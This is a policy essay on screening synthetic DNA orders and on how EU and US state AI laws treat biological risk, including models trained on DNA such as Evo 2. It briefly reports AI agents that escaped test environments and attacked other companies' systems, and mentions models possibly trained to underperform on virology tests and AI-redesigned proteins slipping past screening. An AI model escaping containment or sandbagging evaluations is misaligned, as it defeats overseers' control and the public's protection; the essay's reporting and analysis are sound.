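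The health department revised its guidance in October 2023. Federal Register's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) kept the advice to screen for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins, but added that screening should eventually cover every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. Under the guidance, customers who pass on a sequence of concern should also check the recipient and keep a record, according to ASPR's *Synthetic nucleic acid screening*. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory, were to have the machines check sequences before making them.

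Executive Order 14110 then led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to issue the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* in April 2024. The framework required recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from suppliers that followed it. OSTP wrote in the framework that it expected other funders to adopt the same requirement.

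According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers had to examine each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, and could choose their own software. They could exempt sequences that came from a listed pathogen but posed no known risk. Rutgers told its researchers that a sequence counted as a concern if it was a "best match" to a regulated agent, meaning roughly that it resembled the agent's genetic code more closely than it resembled anything else in the database. The definition was to widen from 13 October 2026 to include sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they come from.

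In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 required officials to revise or replace the framework. Its status was unclear for the next year and a half, so even a careful supplier could hardly have known which standard to prepare for. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* carried a notice that a new version would follow, while ChinaTalk described the old one as scrapped. On 2 October 2026, the lawyer Ashwin Ram still treated the change due on 13 October as binding on suppliers, and noted that the government had not issued its promised compliance guidance (Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

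In advice on the replacement framework, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which brings together researchers, companies and officials, had meanwhile supported the order's call for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" (EBRC, 2025). Weathers (2025), in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, recommended that Congress put the funding condition into law and extend screening beyond federally funded work. The administration could tighten the funding condition without Congress, and that is roughly what it did.

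### The national policy of November 2026

The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline. It takes effect in phases over 340 days, ending about 11 October 2027. The fullest account of its terms is NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two of the organisation's biosecurity specialists.

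Anyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

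NIST will now write the standards for screening orders and verifying customers, and maintain both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It will also red-team the screening tools and the suppliers, testing whether they catch the orders they should. This testing is probably the biggest change, because suppliers largely vouched for themselves under the earlier system. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to 王.

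Benchtop synthesizers are harder to screen because their owners no longer send orders to anyone. The 2024 framework dealt with the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 also requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. These requirements apply to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins is worried about the many already in laboratories, since the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them to.

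The operator of a verified screening tool now reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports to the government any concern it cannot resolve. NIST will set the timelines and procedures for reporting. These details matter because most flagged orders are likely to be innocent, and scientists may not want the FBI to open a file on them over legitimate work such as a vaccine experiment.

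The penalties resemble those in the July policy on high-risk research, including up to five years of ineligibility for federal funding and a link to the False Claims Act. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects institutions' biosafety officers to have a lot of extra work.

NIST has to do most of this quickly, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Endy doubted the money would arrive. If it doesn't, the government will have told grantees to buy only from certified suppliers but won't have the staff to certify those suppliers. Officials would then have to postpone the deadline or accept weaker proof.

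### Who falls outside

NSTM-6 applies to buyers who receive federal life-sciences funding and, indirectly, to suppliers who want to sell to them. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A private company wanting to make a virus from a university's published design could therefore order the DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders.

In practice, coverage will be somewhat wider. A supplier that sells to both universities and private firms may find it simpler to screen everyone than to run two systems, and Esvelt hopes the policy will push companies to do so. The policy calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI notes that it contains no means of enforcing this.

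A supplier that serves only private customers has much less reason to pay for screening, because it gains nothing from certification and can undercut competitors who bear the cost. A buyer with something to hide would also have good reason to prefer that supplier. The funding rule therefore works best on university scientists.

### The two bills in Congress

Only Congress can easily reach the other buyers and suppliers, and two bipartisan bills would do so. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, on 29 January 2026. H.R. 10197 followed in the House of Representatives on 31 August.

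S. 3741 would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Secretary of Commerce would write the rules, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill provides for audits and adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the checks, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. It would also set up a "sandbox" at NIST where developers could try out biosecurity tools. Finally, it would order a review of all the government's biosecurity powers, followed by a plan to fill the gaps.

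The House bill appears to have a narrower purpose. Its official title, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce". That wording suggests that the bill relies on Congress's constitutional power over trade rather than on who receives grants. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, probably this one, as narrower than Cotton's. A narrow bill may be easier to pass, but it would postpone the wider review of biosecurity powers.

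NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. Its preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop synthesizers, for sales to both American and foreign customers. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years, while NIST would test the screening tools, including against AI-designed sequences. This division makes sense because NIST is good at measurement but is not a regulator, and suppliers with no grants to lose need a regulator that can penalize them.

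Neither bill had become law when NTI wrote on 12 November. H.R. 10197 had gone to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. Major American suppliers have endorsed rules for the whole market, and *Open Letter* (2026), which GEN published in June, also calls for mandatory screening. The suppliers' motives are partly commercial, since they already pay for screening and a universal rule would make cheaper rivals pay for it too. That is a reason for someone other than the incumbents to set the details, but it does not make the rule a bad one. Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) lists industry capture of the regulator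 and deadlock in Congress among the risks.

Some states may pass their own laws first. California's Assembly Bill 1864, for example, would set similar requirements. Gammack welcomes the effort but thinks a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### Screening sequences that an AI model designed

Matching works well when a dangerous sequence resembles one in the database. But proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes and do similar jobs, and AI models are increasingly good at finding such alternatives. A redesigned toxin might keep its harmful function while its sequence looks less like the original's. According to *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* in the Hindustan Times, screening software missed some AI-redesigned protein sequences in computer tests that *Science* published in October 2025, and screening companies updated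 their tools before the paper appeared.

Nobody showed that those designs would have been harmful. Still, the problem is likely to grow, because a design model may produce something that biologists have not yet found and that is therefore missing from the database. If the definition of a sequence of concern depends on a name, it has the same weakness as the select-agent list.

Screening by function would assess a sequence by what it does instead of where it comes from. A supplier would need a reference collection that links sequences to harmful effects, with evidence for each link, and software that could predict the effect of a sequence nobody had seen before. Someone would also have to decide how certain a prediction must be to justify delaying an order. The 2023 guidance reflected part of this difficulty by making the change depend on better information about what sequences do.

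There is little evidence for predicting whether a DNA sequence is dangerous. A gene can contribute to disease in one organism and be harmless in another, so the sequence alone may not be enough to tell. Testing a prediction properly could mean making the dangerous thing. In many cases, screening software would be used to assess a design generated by other software, and neither the design nor the assessment would have been tested by experiment. Radical Numerics claims to have a model that can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Such a tool could be useful inside a benchtop machine, but a regulator would need independent testing, of the kind NIST is supposed to provide, before relying on it.

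With a single national list and algorithm, NIST can correct a weakness once when researchers find it and require every verified tool to adopt the correction. But suppliers who all rely on the same algorithm will miss the same threats. Requiring a common minimum of screening while letting suppliers add their own methods would reduce that risk at some extra cost.

Any version will need constant maintenance. A tool that passes NIST's tests in 2027 may do badly on sequences from the design models of 2028, and somebody has to pay for the updates and check that suppliers install them. NSTM-6 only requires a review of the whole policy at least every four years, which is much too slow for this purpose, so the regular work will fall on NIST.

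### Delays and false alarms

According to Gammack, screening already costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning down a sale. A wider definition of "sequences of concern" would raise costs, cause more delays and mean turning down more sales.

Malicious orders are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders in a year, one of them from somebody planning harm, and its software wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless orders. Even if the software also flagged the dangerous order, staff would have to look into about 1,000 harmless ones to find it. These numbers are invented, but false alarms would far outnumber real ones under almost any realistic assumptions. After several hundred false alarms, a tired reviewer may begin to approve flagged orders without checking them properly.

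Shortening the stretch that software examines has a similar effect, because a short sequence is more likely to match something harmless by chance. Large suppliers can spread the expense of better software and trained reviewers over many orders. Small firms may struggle to afford them, which could leave the market to a few big companies. Shared or publicly funded screening tools would help, and the *Hindustan Times* article suggests that India could offer affordable upkeep to its own laboratories and others across the Global South.

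The philanthropic funder Sentinel Bio has goals for both security and easy access by 2030. It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, 90 per cent to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests, and legitimate buyers to get DNA cheaply and easily, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). Meeting the first target could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers not doing both checks, so the funder says policies and disclosures should not make it easy for a malicious buyer to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

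### Orders that cross borders

DNA is easy to order from abroad and ships in small parcels, so customers could move their orders to whichever country has the loosest screening. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. Its Biosecurity Law limits who may buy certain controlled materials, which is different from checking the sequence in every order.

ChinaTalk proposes that the American and Chinese governments include screening in their talks on AI. It argues that China's AI developers release more of their models openly, which makes safeguards inside the models harder to rely on, and that neither government has a strong reason to oppose screening. The second point is plausible, but it is less certain that each government would trust the other's inspectors or share a list of the sequences that worry it.

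In October 2024, the British government issued guidance for suppliers and users, which is listed in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Guidance leaves British suppliers in much the same position as American ones before 2024. The European Commission has gone further by proposing screening duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act, but the European Parliament and national governments must agree on the text before it becomes binding. In August 2026, the Johns Hopkins center described the British and European efforts, and another in New Zealand, as parallel initiatives to the American one.

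Hopkins also suggests that screening could spread without a treaty. If foreign suppliers must screen orders to sell in the American market, they may adopt screening and then apply it to all their customers. NSTM-6 gives them a partial incentive, because it affects only sales to federally funded buyers. S. 3741 would affect every sale to an American customer, so it should give them a stronger incentive. Neither would do much about foreign suppliers that never sell to the United States, which is why she also recommends aligning national rules with international technical standards.

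### Routes that need no DNA order

Gronvall's broader objection is that screening deals with only one way of obtaining a dangerous pathogen. Scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering a synthetic sequence, and some pathogens can be found in nature or in laboratory freezers. The select-agent rules cover some of these other routes. She considers screening necessary, but would also like more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences against any pandemic, natural or deliberate.

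This is a good argument against relying on screening alone, but a weaker one against screening itself, particularly where AI is concerned. A virus that exists only as a computer design cannot be collected from an animal or taken from a freezer, so somebody has to build it, and buying DNA is usually the practical way to start. Esvelt thinks the new policy will make DNA harder to misuse. He hopes suppliers will go on to screen all their customers, which would make it harder for a skilled person working alone, who may well have no federal grant, to get dangerous sequences.

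## What AI laws require on biological risk

The Congressional Research Service notes that the November screening policy places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers. Developers' duties come from AI laws, which do cover biology. Statutes in California, New York and Illinois name biological weapons, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to assess the risk of biological attacks. But most of these duties apply only to very large general-purpose models, and the developer usually decides how much biological risk is too much.

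### The European high-risk list

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III. Like the 2021 draft, the final list has no entry for biological weapons. It also has none for designing proteins and organisms. Under this part of the Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore faces more requirements than one that sells software for redesigning viruses.

The Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so models used for research or prototyping before their release are outside its scope. A university could train a model on viral genomes and use it in its own laboratory without any duty under the Act. The exemption protects ordinary science, but it depends on the model's purpose,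 not on how dangerous the model is.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act addresses biological weapons through its rules on general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Biden's executive order used the same compute threshold for biological models, but the Commission's criterion for what a model generates excludes most models that produce only DNA or protein sequences.

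Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The designation criteria in Annex XIII include the model's types of input and output, such as biological sequences. The Commission could therefore designate a model below the compute threshold because of what it can do in biology, but only if the model counts as general-purpose.

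The definition of systemic risk that accompanies Article 55 of the EU AI Act includes foreseeable harm to public health, safety and public security that can spread at scale. The definition doesn't mention biological weapons, but Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the dangers to consider, including the ways a model could make it easier to develop or use a weapon. A recital creates no duty of its own, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so a developer would have trouble arguing that it had no responsibility to consider biological weapons.

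Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, according to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. These duties still apply if the developer releases the model under an open licence.

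### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a code of practice to help companies comply, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. It is voluntary, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last is for developers of models with systemic risk.

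The safety chapter requires signatories to always assess four risks, including the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. A developer must consider whether its model would make such an attack significantly easier to carry out, or significantly more harmful, at any stage from designing the weapon to using it. This covers advice on obtaining materials and doing laboratory work as well as design.

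A company that signs the Code writes a framework that divides each risk into levels, states which levels it will accept, and explains how it will decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The Code does not set an acceptable level of biological risk. Companies can decline to sign, but the EU AI Act then requires them to show the Commission that they comply with it by other adequate means, which gives them a good reason to sign.

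### European enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with a longer transition period for models already on the market. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No American law on frontier AI gives a regulator comparable powers.

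The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

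In November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped from their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said an investigation was possible.

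None of this publicly known activity has been specifically about biology. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen sees the present risks mainly in cybersecurity and described biological weapons as a more serious future danger. The cyber incidents are still a warning for biology, where the Commission would depend even more on developers' own reports. A company may notice and complain if an agent breaks into its systems, but if a chatbot gives a user dangerous laboratory advice, the developer may be the only one in a position to know.

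### How three American states define the risk

In the United States, the closest equivalents are state laws. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and then asking a group of experts for advice. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' definitions of catastrophic risk as virtually identical.

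All three laws apply to "frontier models". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines these as models that are meant for general use and were trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

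A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. The others concern crimes that a model commits without meaningful human supervision, and escaping human control.

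These thresholds are fairly high. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people, so an attack limited to that scale would not meet the definition on casualties. The letters' economic impact exceeded $1 billion, but the laws count only damage to property, and a court would have to decide how much of the cost of cleaning contaminated buildings qualified. Developers are unlikely to calculate potential harm this precisely, and a model that could help with anthrax could probably help with something worse. Still, the definition is about mass casualties and does not cover every biological crime.

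The laws also exclude risks from information that anyone can already find in a "substantially similar form" without a foundation model. The aim is to count only what the model adds, which specialists call uplift. This is reasonable, because otherwise a chatbot that repeated a textbook could be treated as creating a catastrophic risk. But a language model may help a novice most by gathering scattered facts and explaining why an experiment failed. Every fact in its answer might be public even though the advice as a whole is not. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers such advice, and none of the three statutes settles whether it does.

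### What California requires

A large developer in California must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards the developer applies, its use of outside testers and the security of its unreleased model weights. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

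Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an incident involving biological weapons usually becomes reportable only after harm has occurred. If a user obtained detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus and the company closed the account before anyone was hurt, the case would not seem to meet the definition unless the model had also deceived its developer. Public health officials would probably still want to know about it.

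California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for a company's failure to follow its own framework. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01 per cent of that revenue, while the European maximum would be about $300 million. The Californian penalty applies only to large developers. A company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and publish basic information about the model, but faces no penalty under the Act for failing to do so.

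Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to find violations. This seems largely right, since the law does not provide for inspections. It protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a violation, and they are probably the best placed to notice a skipped biological test.

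### New York's regulator and Illinois' auditors

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that rewrote most of it on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

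The more important difference is that New York will have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with the office and pay for its work. The office can write rules and require companies to report or publish more, so it could ask for more detail on biological testing without a new statute. It has no clear power to stop a company from releasing a model. The final law also left out the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

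Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin in 2028. From then on, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to have an audit every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

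The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any important deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit addresses a problem with SB 53, which gives outsiders no easy way to check whether a company did the tests it promised. Penalties match New York's, and only the Attorney General can seek them, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

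The audits have limits for biology. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety, but does not need access to anyone who knows about pathogens. Companies may redact material to protect public safety, and details of biological tests are among the first things a responsible company would remove. Most importantly, the auditor checks the company against its own framework, so a company with a weak biological threshold could pass every audit. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which makes companies disclose what they do without letting officials decide which products are good.

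### Federal plans, tests and promises

Congress has not passed a general law on AI. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a short section on biosecurity, mostly about DNA. It called for federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for this to be enforced rather than left to voluntary statements. It also called for a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The November 2026 screening policy carries out much of the first proposal.

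For AI models themselves, the plan relied on testing. It gave a leading role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of NIST that evaluates advanced models for national security risks, including biological ones. Companies take part through voluntary agreements. The center can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, but the company can release the model without passing the center's tests.

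President Trump's order of June 2026 asked companies to give the government voluntary access to their models but did not require them to seek approval, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Voluntary testing may still be valuable, particularly where government testers know classified facts about weapons that a company's staff do not. But it works only for companies that cooperate, and a developer under commercial pressure could decide not to wait for the results.

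Some bills go further. The Congressional Research Service mentions S. 3952, a Senate bill that includes measures against the unintended use of AI to develop biological threats. The most developed proposal for frontier models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws.

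### Attempts to override the state laws

Many technology companies prefer one national standard, and the administration has tried to provide it partly by weakening state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

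An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has argued since the order appeared (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But pressure can still work before a bill becomes law. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had passed a committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

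Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 includes a clause saying it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June that would have overridden them for three years. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the parts of the state laws that deal with biological weapons, so the remaining rules on biological risk would depend almost entirely on the federal replacement.

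Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is now reworking her bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The bill would need to be reintroduced in January, like others that have not passed.

The argument for federal rules on biological risk is good, because pathogens can cross state borders and the federal government has the classified knowledge and the laboratories. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He objects to freezing state laws for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI". The dispute is over whether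 Congress should remove the state duties before it has passed federal rules that are at least as strong.

### Britain and China

Britain has no law on frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models with their developers' cooperation. The Straits Times reports that ministers are considering new legislation on biological weapons, possibly including compulsory screening of DNA orders. They are also considering whether to intervene when AI companies form close partnerships with academic institutions that hold large genome datasets. Such intervention would regulate what data developers can train on, which neither the EU Act nor the American state laws do for biology.

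China has no general AI law either. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to undergo a security assessment before offering certain services to the public, but they mostly regulate the content those services generate. A framework from a national standards committee, first published in 2024, mentions nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and advises developers to keep sensitive data on them out of training sets. It is guidance and has no penalties. A Chinese company that sells a model in Europe must comply with the EU Act, and Arab48 reports that the Commission's requests in August went to Chinese companies too.

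### Who decides how much risk is too much

Under SB 53, two companies could treat the same biological danger differently. One might hold back a model as soon as it gives useful laboratory help to someone with a basic science degree. Another might wait until the model could help an expert design a new pathogen. Both would comply by publishing their thresholds, testing their models against them and reporting the results. A company could also raise its threshold shortly before a release if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

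The state laws penalize a developer for failing to follow its framework or for misleading the public about it, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. They don't let officials reject a framework because it allows too much risk. These officials work in emergency management, financial services and the offices of attorneys general, so they aren't obviously qualified to judge questions of biology.

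The EU Act is a partial exception because it can give a regulator the final decision. It requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and the Commission can demand more safeguards or restrict a model if it disagrees with the developer's assessment. But the Commission has not published a limit on the biological risk a model may pose, and it has not yet restricted a model on biological grounds. Virkkunen said that a company should not sell a system it considers very dangerous, which still leaves the first judgement to the company.

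There are good reasons for this flexibility. Biological risk has no agreed unit, so a legislature would have to choose something it could measure, such as a score on a test of virology knowledge, and a high score does not prove that a model could help somebody make a weapon. Developers might train their models to do badly on the test, or new models might make it useless within a year. Publishing a very precise limit could also reveal to attackers which kinds of help the safeguards were designed to allow.

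California's legislators gave a similar reason in the findings at the start of SB 53, writing that the frontier of AI was evolving rapidly and that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind it. They accepted that these companies might pose catastrophic risks later, and that further legislation might then be necessary. The state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

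Developers also know their models better than a regulator does, at least at first. Some had safety frameworks before any law required them, and the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 covers biological risks. OpenAI has also offered up to $50,000 to people who can find a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. A statute that prescribed one method of testing in 2025 might have discouraged experiments like this one. The state laws instead make the company's promises public and enforceable, which is better than a policy it could quietly ignore.

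These arguments are much stronger for letting companies choose their tests than for letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator can let companies try different methods and still reject an obviously reckless threshold. The company earns money from releasing the model, while most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people. Leaving the acceptable level of risk to the company is therefore hardest to justify when the possible harm is greatest.

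### The laws compared

The three state laws share their thresholds and their wording on weapons, so the main differences among them are in reporting, auditing and penalties.

| Law | Applies to | Words on biological weapons | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Recital 110 and the voluntary Code of Practice | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
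| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | "Expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a weapon | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Framework; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
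| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Incident reports within 72 hours; framework and yearly independent audit from 2028 | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal measures | Companies that agree to take part | Biological risks are among the subjects of federal testing | Voluntary access and testing | None | None |

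## AI models trained on biological data

European and American laws on advanced AI mostly apply to models that can do many kinds of work. They may not cover a model trained only on DNA, which has a narrow use and may well come from a university laboratory with little or no revenue. Such a model might still be more useful than any chatbot to someone who wanted to redesign a virus.

### What the models take in and produce

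Many biological models learn as language models do, by predicting the next item in a sequence, but the items are DNA letters or the amino acids that make up proteins instead of pieces of words. Other models learn from protein structures or from laboratory measurements, such as how tightly a protein binds to a cell. Some models score a sequence, for example by estimating whether a mutation damages a gene, and others generate new sequences. According to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*, a model can generate DNA intended for a species and level of gene activity that the user specifies.

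Evo 2 is one of the largest of these models. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with the chip company NVIDIA and researchers from Stanford and two University of California campuses, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and from viruses that infect bacteria. The model can take in a million DNA letters at once.

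Evo 2 estimates how likely a stretch of DNA is, based on its training data. A mutation that makes a sequence much less likely is often harmful, so researchers can use these estimates to interpret changes in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. The model can also continue a sequence. Given the beginning of a very small bacterial genome, it generated about 600,000 more letters of DNA, and nearly 70 per cent of the genes in them resembled known protein families, according to other software. It also generated DNA resembling a yeast chromosome, but with fewer genes than a real one.

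Universities build most publicly documented biological models, according to *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI. Companies account for a much larger share of the best-known models. The survey may miss many models that drug companies build for their own use and never describe publicly.

Academic developers have good reasons to share their work, since other scientists need the model to check a published result and many want to adapt it to their own problem. Brixi and colleagues released Evo 2's weights, code and training data under an open-source licence so that others could examine and build on them. Most models are less open. Epoch AI found that 23 per cent of models had open weights, while 58 per cent came with the code needed to run them and 46 per cent with their training data. But withholding a small model's weights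 does little to restrict it if the code and data are public, because a competent user can train an equivalent one.

### Evo 2 and the compute thresholds

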